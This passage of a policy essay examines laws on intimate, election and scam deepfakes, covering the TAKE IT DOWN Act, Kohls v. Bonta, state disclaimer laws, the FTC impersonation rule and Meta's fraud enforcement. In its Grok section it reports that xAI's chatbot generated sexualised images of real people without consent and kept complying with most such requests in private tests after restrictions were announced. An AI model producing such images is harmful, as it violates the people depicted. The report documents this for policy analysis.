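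The study does not test the 48-hour duty, which took effect eight months after its data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three sites were taking anything down during the study. They found that a new criminal penalty and the loss of a major site did not noticeably discourage the people who post and request these images. A forum that exists to host them may also ignore removal requests until the FTC or the Justice Department acts against it. The duty probably helps victims most on mainstream platforms, which have something to lose and where the victims' acquaintances are.

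Evidence on other communities is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite work showing that some bans reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them, and other work that tracked users as they moved to less visible places. In a 2021 study of two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites, Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues found that posting and the arrival of newcomers fell after the move, but the remaining users in one of the communities became more toxic. In the net-benefit formula, d was well below 1 and h may have been above 1. For intimate images, the fall in newcomers is valuable in itself because fewer people see each picture.

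FOSTA and SESTA, the 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking, are a less hopeful precedent. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed around the time Congress passed them. Within months, advertising and visits had grown on sites outside US jurisdiction, and researchers found no effect on violence against women.

### Nudify services and Grok

People who sell nudify tools have a commercial reason to move elsewhere when they are blocked. When Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a group of such apps in June 2025, it said that some advertisers quickly set up new domains to replace the ones it had blocked. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro similarly describe creators and platforms that turned to cryptocurrency, fringe advertising networks or sales elsewhere after mainstream payment companies withdrew. Customers can still find the tools through search engines. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab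 (2026) cites a 2025 study in which searches for common names of these services on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one working tool within the first 20 results.

These sellers are hard to reach, but Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is large and has a known address. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to the chatbot on X, and users began asking it in public replies to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images within weeks, including images of children.

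X responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation on the platform to paying users, though the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and add restrictions where such content is illegal. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the change "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

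Nine Reuters reporters then tested the private chatbot by uploading photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asking for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. The public account no longer produced "the same flood" of such images (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*). Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January, though that figure alone doesn't show how many of the people were real.

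xAI's design shifted this activity to the private route by closing only the public one. Each image is probably less harmful at first, because no audience sees it in the thread, but the user can still download it and post it anywhere.

The public route was not fully closed either. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026. In 50,041 of them, Grok had produced an image that the researchers could still retrieve. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. Excluding 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%. The researchers have no data from before January, so they cannot tell whether the restrictions lowered the rate, but the images continued to appear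 throughout the five weeks.

They found that 56% of the cases came from 170 repeat users, and nine people accounted for a fifth. Suspending a few accounts would have prevented many of the images, at least until those users opened new accounts.

Of the cases, 42% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, but many others changed an outfit, a pose or the shape of a body, and a request could contain several edits. A large share of the resulting pictures would probably fall outside the US Act because the person is not naked. What counted as an intimate deepfake was not always obvious to the researchers. Their detection model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reader confirmed only 58% of them. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they agreed substantially but not completely, differing over whether the person was real and whether the image was intimate.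 Even if consent is a clear test, somebody has to answer those two questions before applying it.

### From posts to tools

Fontana and colleagues explain why a rule on posts is a poor fit for Grok on X. Making and posting a sexual deepfake used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere. On X, a single public reply did all of this. The woman can request removal only after the image is in the thread and she has found it. Li criticises the Act for leaving survivors to find and report the images.

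A rule on image-generation tools applies before an image exists, needs no request from the victim, and has far fewer targets than a rule on images. The tool is hard to define, however. A ban on services that advertise themselves as nudifiers is easy to apply, but it would not have covered Grok, which people also use to check facts and draw cartoons. A ban on every system capable of producing such an image would cover most image editors. A duty on general-purpose tools to take precautions falls between these two bans, but it is a standard, because someone must decide how good the precautions have to be. Fontana and colleagues argue that safeguards must evaluate a whole conversation and its images, since a series of small edits can add up to abuse.

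Governments have started to regulate tools anyway, and their measures are at different stages.

In 2026, European Union legislators agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that enforcement would start in December 2026, so the ban has no enforcement record yet. The European Commission is also using an existing law, the Digital Services Act, under which it opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 over the risks of putting Grok on the platform. That law sets a general standard, requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission did not need a new definition of a nudifier to investigate.

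Since early 2026 it has been a crime in the United Kingdom to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, so the offence no longer depends on publication. According to the Oversight Board's ruling, the UK has a 48-hour removal window, the same as the US, while India gives platforms 24 hours. In January 2026 the UK government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise nudification apps. Ofcom, which enforces platforms' duties over illegal content under the Online Safety Act, has investigated X over Grok.

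In the United States, the federal Act does not regulate tools, except as the FTC has applied it in warning letters. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, has no sympathy for Grok or nudify apps but thinks xAI has a good case because he considers the law far too broad. If he is right, the broad wording will have given xAI, which has the best-known tool, a way to defeat the ban for everyone. A law limited to services built and sold for undressing people would be safer in court but would not cover Grok.

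None of these laws can do much about images made with a model that runs on someone's own computer. The UK's creation offence covers these images in principle, but the police will mostly learn of them when somebody publishes them or threatens to.

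## Election deepfake laws in the United States

A woman shown in a fake nude can demand its removal by stating that she did not consent. Legislators cannot give candidates the same power over fake videos, because voters and rivals must be free to mock politicians without their permission. A law on election deepfakes therefore has to depend on whether a fake deceives voters or harms a candidate, and opposing campaigns will rarely agree about that. The First Amendment also protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

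Congress has not passed a law on AI in campaign ads. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write an AI rule. It said instead that an existing ban on campaigns fraudulently posing as their opponents applies regardless of the technology used.

Thirty-one states had election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to a count that Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, cites in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, leaving 29 in effect in August, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

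### How legislatures limit the laws

Legislatures have kept these laws narrow by subject, date, intent and disclaimer. The laws usually cover media in which a candidate appears to say or do something they never said or did, though some also cover election officials and voting equipment. Louisiana's June 2026 law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no AI warning there. Most of these laws would probably not cover fake footage of a riot in a swing state because it shows no candidate, even though it might change more votes than a fake speech.

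More than half of the 28 states with election deepfake laws in January 2026 restricted only material distributed within a set number of days before an election, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Texas's window is 30 days, while Maryland's ban applies all year. A window keeps the law out of ordinary political argument and applies it when candidates have the least time to reply. But a campaign can release a fake the day before the window opens, and the fake may mislead voters before the law applies.

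Intent requirements protect people who share a fake believing it is real. Maryland's May 2026 law is especially demanding of prosecutors. They must show that the defendant created, used or circulated the deepfake knowingly or recklessly, that the result was false in a way that matters, and that the aim was, for example, to sway how someone votes. The statute also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. Langehennig notes that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically break the law.

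The disclaimer is the most important of the four limits. Of the 31 states, 28 require a disclosure, and in many of them an advertiser who adds it can keep showing the fabricated scene. Only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes even with a warning. Louisiana's warning describes how the ad was made but doesn't address whether its accusation is true. The Republican National Committee labelled its 2023 ad about an imagined second Biden term "Built entirely with AI imagery", and a label like this doesn't stop an ad from circulating.

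The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) notes that some election deepfake laws do not mention AI specifically. These laws can therefore apply to media faked by other means, but even they will usually not cover an old clip with a false caption.

### Two Californian laws and one from Minnesota

California passed two laws in September 2024, one for people who distribute election deepfakes (AB 2839) and one for the platforms that host them (AB 2655). Minnesota had made distributing such deepfakes a crime in 2023.

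| | California AB 2839 | California AB 2655 | Minnesota's 2023 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | People and groups that distribute election communications | Large online platforms | Anyone who distributes a deepfake |
| What the fake shows | A candidate, an election official, an elected official in connection with the vote, or voting equipment | Much the same | Any real person who did not consent |
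| Period | 120 days before an election, and up to 60 days after it for some content | Much the same for removal | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and the voting period before an election |
| State of mind | Knowing that the content is false, or reckless about it | Knowing that a reported post qualifies, or reckless about it | Knowing that it is a deepfake, or reckless about it, and intending to injure a candidate or influence the result |
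| Effect of a disclaimer | Excuses satire, and candidates' fakes of themselves | Platforms had to label some fakes that they did not have to remove | None stated |
| Who enforces | Candidates, committees, officials and any recipient, through lawsuits | Candidates, officials and state lawyers, through lawsuits | Prosecutors, with court orders also available to candidates and the person shown |

AB 2839 defined "materially deceptive" content as audio or visual media that was intentionally and digitally created or modified, and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers challenged the law, quotes this definition from the court's decision. The definition is nearly technology-neutral, since it covers skilful edits made in ordinary software.

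The definition works much like the "reasonable person" test for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. AB 2839 also required that the fake be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. This was harder to judge than whether a fake met the definition, because nobody can say in advance which joke will cost a candidate support. AB 2839 was therefore a narrow standard, even though it set precise dates for when it applied.

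Who enforces a law also matters. AB 2839 let any recipient of the content sue for damages, which cost the state almost nothing but exposed satirists to lawsuits from any viewer they offended. AB 2655 instead left the judgement to platforms, which had to remove posts after users reported them. This gave platforms the same reason to remove too much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. Minnesota relies mainly on prosecutors, who will bring few cases and can hardly finish one before election day.

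### Why both narrow and broad bans are vulnerable

American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its subject. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws meet that standard. A ban on fake videos of candidates is likely to face this test, because a judge must consider what a video is about to decide whether the ban applies.

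Courts can treat gaps in an election deepfake law, known as under-inclusion, as evidence that the law is unconstitutional. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not restricted other violent entertainment. If a state bans a fabricated video of a candidate but not a leaflet that tells the same lie, a court may doubt that the state is trying to stop the lie.

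In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, although they could still ask through a committee. The majority held that a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

Legislators might try to close the gaps by banning all harmful falsehoods in campaigns, but the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez* would be an obstacle. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal law made it a crime to lie about military medals, and six justices voted to strike it down.

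Four of the six justices rejected any general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. They accepted that the government may punish fraud, perjury and defamation, but said those offences involve more than falsity, such as a loss to a victim or damage to a court's work. They added that the government could have answered lies like Alvarez's by publishing a list of medal holders. The other two applied a less strict test but warned that laws against political lies would let officials choose whom to prosecute.

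Lower courts have applied *Alvarez* to elections. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions. Another appeals court struck down Ohio's law on false campaign statements two years later.

A deepfake law limited to elections can be challenged for singling out a topic, and a broader one for punishing falsehood itself. Lawmakers have some options between the two. In 2018 the Supreme Court remarked that states may forbid messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures, which would cover a cloned voice giving the wrong election day. In 2010 it upheld disclaimers that tell viewers who paid for a political ad, so a requirement to label AI-generated media has a better chance of surviving a challenge than a ban.

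Maryland also requires public correction, the remedy that the four justices preferred. The state's top election administrator must publicly correct false information about voting procedures, rights or results after receiving a credible report of it. The administrator may also ask a court to order its removal, but cannot seek such an order against an online service that hosts other people's posts.

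### The ruling in Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. Governor Gavin Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal and signed both Californian bills on 17 September. Kohls sued the same day. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later also challenged the laws.

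According to the federal court's order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California's first defence of AB 2839 was that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and that a safe harbour protected parody and satire. If Judge John Mendez had accepted this, the speech the law restricted would have resembled defamation, which states can still punish under *Alvarez*.

On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839, California's election deepfake law. The law covered fakes that were merely likely to hurt a candidate's prospects, without proof of actual harm, so it reached well beyond defamation. Mendez reasoned that voters, rivals and the press could answer a false video with true speech, and that candidates could still sue under older laws. He called the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He also rejected the safe harbour for satire, because it required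 a disclaimer as large as the largest other text on the screen. On the plaintiff Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, that disclaimer would have left almost no room for the video itself.

In August 2025, the court in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down all of AB 2839, California's election deepfake law, granting summary judgment without a trial (Mendez, 2025). It held that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. A gap in the law's coverage created the viewpoint problem and hurt it in court. The law covered a fake that would damage a candidate but not one that would flatter the same candidate, such as a video of a rescue that never took place.

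He also found the law too vague. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, the court held that the unclear boundaries of electoral harm did not amount to "objective, workable standards". Some legal theorists like vague standards because they keep people well away from prohibited conduct. First Amendment law treats this effect as an injury because some of the speech people give up is lawful.

AB 2655, which required platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes near elections, failed for a different reason. Earlier in August, Mendez ruled for the platforms and creators who had challenged this requirement (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The ruling was based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post (WashU Law, *Political Media*). Because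 states cannot override federal law, this objection would apply to a state removal duty however carefully it was drafted. It does not apply to the 48-hour removal duty for intimate images because Congress created that duty itself.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. Both sides had filed their main briefs with the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, by March 2026. HLLI describes the challengers' brief as a defence of the ruling on AB 2655. The challengers argue that Section 230 overrides the law, and that the law violates the First Amendment by discriminating against political content and pushing platforms to remove too much. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports them. The appeal appears to be still undecided in early December 2026. If the Ninth Circuit relies on Section 230 alone, it need not decide whether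 a state may ban election deepfakes.

### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

Kohls, whose videos gave him a winning case in California, also sued in Minnesota with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, found that Kohls could not seek a preliminary injunction against the law because he labels his videos as parody. A reasonable person would not take them for real, she found, so they were not deepfakes under Minnesota's definition.

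On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit rejected Franson's request to suspend the law. It agreed that waiting 16 months after the law passed to make the request undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The law stayed in force, but the court did not need to decide whether it was constitutional.

X's suit against Minnesota, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, has gone no further on that question. X argued that the statute was vague and overbroad and interfered with the company's editorial choices. In July 2025 Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

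On 2 December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim, because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. She reasoned that X had no evidence that it ever distributed deepfakes "with the specific intent to injure a candidate", as its lawyer admitted, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* lists no later ruling, and no court appears to have decided X's First Amendment claim since.

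The intent condition that protects the statute from X also limits its use. If X does not break the law by hosting a fake whose maker wants to swing an election, the state has to find the maker. That may be easy if the maker is a campaign that buys television time, but hard if it is an anonymous account. California's AB 2655 put the duty on companies that a court could easily reach, which brought it into conflict with Section 230.

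### What deepfakes did in 2024

Many people expected AI fakes to distort the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They asked whether someone had meant to deceive and how much the same deception would have cost without AI.

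Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases they studied. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it at meetings with voters. For each of the deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring an actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop instead of using AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that demand for misinformation mattered more than the supply of tools.

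The review supports the Oversight Board's criticism of Meta after the altered Biden video, that a policy should depend on the harm media causes and not on the software used to make it. It also suggests that campaigns could easily switch to another technique. In the net-benefit formula, a simple edit that deceives as well as an AI clip has an h close to 1.

However, WIRED could list only the uses that someone had noticed, so its sample doesn't show how often convincing fakes went undetected. Some experts interviewed by PolitiFact thought precautions had helped. Meta required political advertisers to disclose AI, and OpenAI barred campaigns from using its tools. If so, the quiet year was partly a result of these policies and doesn't prove they were unnecessary.

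One American case resembled the predicted threat. Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned it. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a general law against deceptive caller identification, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The commission's case required proof about a phone number, which is much easier to establish than an effect on voters.

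### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 cycle than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle. For 2026, it had identified 33 ads with about $20 million in spending by May, and 164 with almost $80 million by early September. By 11 October, it had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

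After the election, Deck (2026), citing Poynter, reported that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

These numbers cover uses of AI whether or not they were deceptive. Some campaigns used it only to generate a handshake that they would otherwise have bought as stock footage. At the other extreme, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad with an artificial version of his opponent, James Talarico. The fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico accused Paxton's side of "lying about a candidate in this race".

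Texas has banned election deepfakes since 2019, but only in the last 30 days before an election. In 2025, the Texas House passed a bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

In an October survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 84% also objected to generating a voice that sounds like a campaign's own candidate. Travis Ridout, the Wesleyan project's co-director, told Rogelberg that an ad may influence even people who recognise it as AI, because they remember the false claim.

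People outside the campaigns also made much of the AI content. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, fans made many of the widely shared videos of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California's 2026 primaries, and of his opponents, and Pratt shared many of them. A disclosure rule for paid ads would not apply to these fans, but a law covering every post would also apply to thousands of people making jokes.

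### Whether the laws made a difference

Only 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer, although Greenwood counts 30 states that require one in some form. The share among all AI ads is probably lower. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the researchers found ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only labelled ads, and unlabelled ads with subtle AI scenery are easy to miss.

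No published figures appear to compare disclosure in states with and without laws, so it is not yet known whether the laws increased disclosure. The ads ran in 34 states. Since 29 states had laws in force in August and 21 did not, at least 13 of the 34 had a law. Campaigns therefore did not confine AI ads to unregulated states, but these counts do not show which ads broke a law. An advertiser who used an AI-generated handshake, advertised before the window opened or supported a federal candidate in Louisiana may not have had to disclose the use of AI.

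AI campaign ads have run both in states that require disclosure and in states that don't. They aired in Kansas's Senate race and a Missouri House race, and neither state requires disclosure, according to Higginbotham (2026) in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*. New York does require it. Yet Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second ad there in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walked through a park and made themselves look bad. Small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but didn't mention AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, Goldin (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*.

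The first test of Oregon's 2024 disclosure law involved Jonathan Lockwood, who posted many AI videos while seeking a Republican nomination for Congress. OPB (2026) reported in July that the Secretary of State's office was investigating him, but he had already lost the primary in May. A penalty after the vote can still discourage future candidates, but it does not inform the people who watched the videos that the scenes were artificial.

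The penalties may also be small compared with ad budgets. Average spending per ad in the October count was about $620,000, though a few expensive ads probably raise that figure. Louisiana's maximum fine for leaving out a required warning is $2,000, about 0.3% of the average. The law also allows up to two years in prison when the violation damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, which should worry a campaign manager more. But a local district attorney would generally have to bring the case, and few will want to prosecute a politician's staff over an ad.

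Under stricter enforcement, if one party makes about 90% of the ads, an official who applies the law evenly will investigate that party far more often. Its supporters will suspect bias, especially if the official belongs to the other party. The two justices who wrote separately in *Alvarez* feared that officials would enforce the law selectively, but here even an honest official would struggle to look impartial.

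To measure the laws' effect, a researcher would have to compare only ads that a typical statute covers, which are realistic fakes of a candidate shown within the statute's pre-election window. Online ads would need to be analyzed separately because Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisers applies in every state. A good design would compare the same national group's ads across states, since the group's habits stay the same while its legal duty changes. The Wesleyan count could supply the data, but 220 ads spread over 34 states would leave few for each comparison.

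### What a disclaimer costs the candidate who uses it

Labels can backfire on the candidates who use them, which gives campaigns a reason to leave them out that has little to do with the size of the fine. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the labels in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024) by showing about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates. Some viewers saw an ad with no disclaimer, and others saw it with the wording that either Florida or Michigan prescribes. Florida's wording states that the ad was created wholly or partly with generative AI. Michigan's states that the ad was manipulated by technical means and shows speech or conduct that did not occur.

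Viewers found the candidate who had made the ad less trustworthy and less appealing when it carried a disclaimer. In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker but not the candidate under attack. The candidates were fictional, so viewers' prior opinions of them could not affect the results, but real partisans may forgive a label on their own side's ad. Ridout thinks Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads, which would make the labels less damaging to the party that runs most of them.

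If a label on an attack ad hurts its sponsor, a disclaimer law deters deceptive fakes almost as well as a ban, because a campaign that expects the state to enforce the law has no reason to make one. Without enforcement, campaigns gain by leaving the label out, and candidates who obey the law lose support to rivals who ignore it. For example, if a label would cut the value of a $600,000 ad by a tenth, the campaign gains $60,000 by omitting it, and even a $2,000 fine that was sure to be imposed would not deter it.

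Broad labeling requirements also hurt candidates who use AI harmlessly. A candidate who generates a sunset for the background of a positive ad has deceived nobody, but under wording like Florida's the viewer learns only that AI played some part. Michigan's wording is more informative and suits only ads that show invented conduct. States could therefore require labels only on realistic fakes of real people, which would make most of the unlabelled stock footage in the Wesleyan count lawful.

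An AI disclaimer is harder to defend in court if it loses votes for the candidate who uses it. Judges accept election disclosure rules more readily than bans because they consider disclosure a lighter burden on speech. Opponents of AI disclaimers can now cite an experiment in which a disclaimer measurably reduced the candidate's support. A state could reply that the loss comes from voters learning a true fact about the ad, which is the purpose of disclosure. That argument is strong if the ad contains a fabricated speech but weak if AI only generated an image of a sunset.

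## Scam deepfakes and the general ban on fraud

Laws against fraud do not have the First Amendment problems of election deepfake laws. Someone who uses a deepfake to sell a worthless investment is already subject to the general ban on fraud, which the United States has enforced since long before AI. Scam ads are the best available test of how well a general standard works against synthetic media.

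### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out a test for deception with three parts:

- There is a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a particular group, such as people with a serious illness, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
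- The misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

An ad in which a clone of a famous footballer recommends an app is deceptive under the FTC's test because it conveys that he recommends the app, a reasonable fan may believe this, and his recommendation is a reason to download it. The test doesn't mention AI, so an ad with a lookalike actor or an invented quotation under a real photograph would also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

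Materiality is easier to judge in scams than in politics. California's election law required a judgement about whether a fake would hurt a candidate's chances, whereas a scam ad is meant to make the viewer do something, usually pay, so the purpose of the lie is plain. The FTC's standard covers every product and technique, but it is tied to buying, so a fake video of a bursting dam that sells nothing is mostly outside the agency's reach.

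The FTC has to prove its case against a particular seller. It must identify who placed the ad, which is hard if the account holder is abroad and using a false name, and show what the ad conveyed to a reasonable viewer. If another scammer copies the video, the FTC has to bring another case. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so the agency's staff and budget limit enforcement.

### The impersonation rule

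Congress lets the FTC write rules that define particular deceptive practices in detail. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) bans posing as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either. It took effect on 1 April 2024, more than two years after the first public notice in December 2021.

Pretending to be the tax office was already deceptive, so the rule mainly changed the remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the lender AMG Capital Management, that the FTC could not use its usual route into federal court to recover victims' money. Under the general ban alone, the FTC normally has to win an administrative case before it can sue for refunds. When someone breaks a rule, it can go straight to court for refunds and civil penalties, with the same maximum of $53,088 per violation that platforms face over intimate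 images. The consumer group Truth in Advertising supported the rule partly because of the AMG decision, according to its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*.

The FTC can use a rule and a standard together, much as Weisbach proposed for tax. On 13 April 2026 it obtained a temporary restraining order against a student loan debt relief company, alleging violations of the FTC Act, the impersonation rule and two other laws, according to the newsletter *Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

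The general ban on fraud covers both a scammer who clones a bank employee's voice and one who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, but the narrow rule covers only the first.

In March 2024 the FTC proposed to close the gap by extending its rule to the impersonation of individuals. It was responding to a surge in complaints, including some about deepfakes, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (2024). The proposal would also have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. The FTC asked whether this liability should extend to AI platforms that create images, video or text.

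The FTC held an informal hearing on the proposal on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and appears to have taken it no further. In its latest regulatory plan, the FTC criticises "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration and prioritises enforcing existing law. Fake celebrity endorsements in the United States therefore still fall mainly under the general standard.

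### The Ronaldo video

Platforms also have general bans on fraud, and the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* examines how Meta applied one. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to recommend Plinko, an online game. The imitation voice did not match his lips. The video claimed that average players earned more from the game than teachers, bus drivers or grocery workers earned in Brazil, and told viewers to download an app, but the link led to a different game, Bubble Shooter.

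The video got more than 600,000 views, and over 50 users reported it. One of them reported it as a scam, appealed when nothing happened, and then went to the Board. Meta gave neither the report nor the appeal enough priority for a person to look at it. The post had also run as a paid ad. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules, but this did not prompt a check of the post itself, which Meta removed only after the Board had selected the case.

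Meta's fraud policy bans pretending to be a famous person in order to defraud people. But the ban is escalation-only, like the High Risk labels, so ordinary reviewers could not have removed the video under it. Meta told the Board that specialists had to check that the celebrity had not really endorsed the product, and that reviewers in different regions might disagree about what a "fake persona" is. The first reason is partly convincing, because reviewers could not tell from the video whether Ronaldo had a contract with a game company.

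In 2025 the Board ruled that Meta should have removed the post when users reported it. It thought Meta was probably leaving up a great deal of fraud to avoid mistakes about a few genuine endorsements, although celebrities who really do endorse products often have other protection, such as a contact at Meta. When the Board searched Meta's public library of ads, it found more than 3,900 active ads for Plinko apps, some with similar deepfakes. It also found ordinary posts in which a fake Mark Zuckerberg recommended the game. (The FTC's rule arguably covers a fake Zuckerberg, because he is an officer of a business, but not a fake Ronaldo.)

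The Board recommended that Meta let ordinary reviewers enforce the ban and give them signs to look for, such as watermarks or speech that doesn't match the lips. That would have caught this video. But bad lip-syncing is a flaw of 2024 tools, and a checklist that relies on it will miss more fakes as generators improve.

Meta's spam policy contains a more mundane rule that might last longer. It prohibits links that promise one thing and deliver something substantially different, and the Board found that the post broke this rule as well. A reviewer could have established that by clicking the link, without knowing anything about Ronaldo's contracts or how the video was made. The rule would not have helped if the link had led to Plinko, and in this case nobody reviewed the post.

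Meta replied in August 2025 that it was assessing the recommendation's feasibility (*AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, 2025). It was still enforcing the ban only on escalation, but was building tools to help reviewers match celebrities' faces.

### How sure Meta had to be

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles from November and December 2025 in which Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

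Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. These "penalty bids" reduced the profit and reach of scams, but Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still ran.

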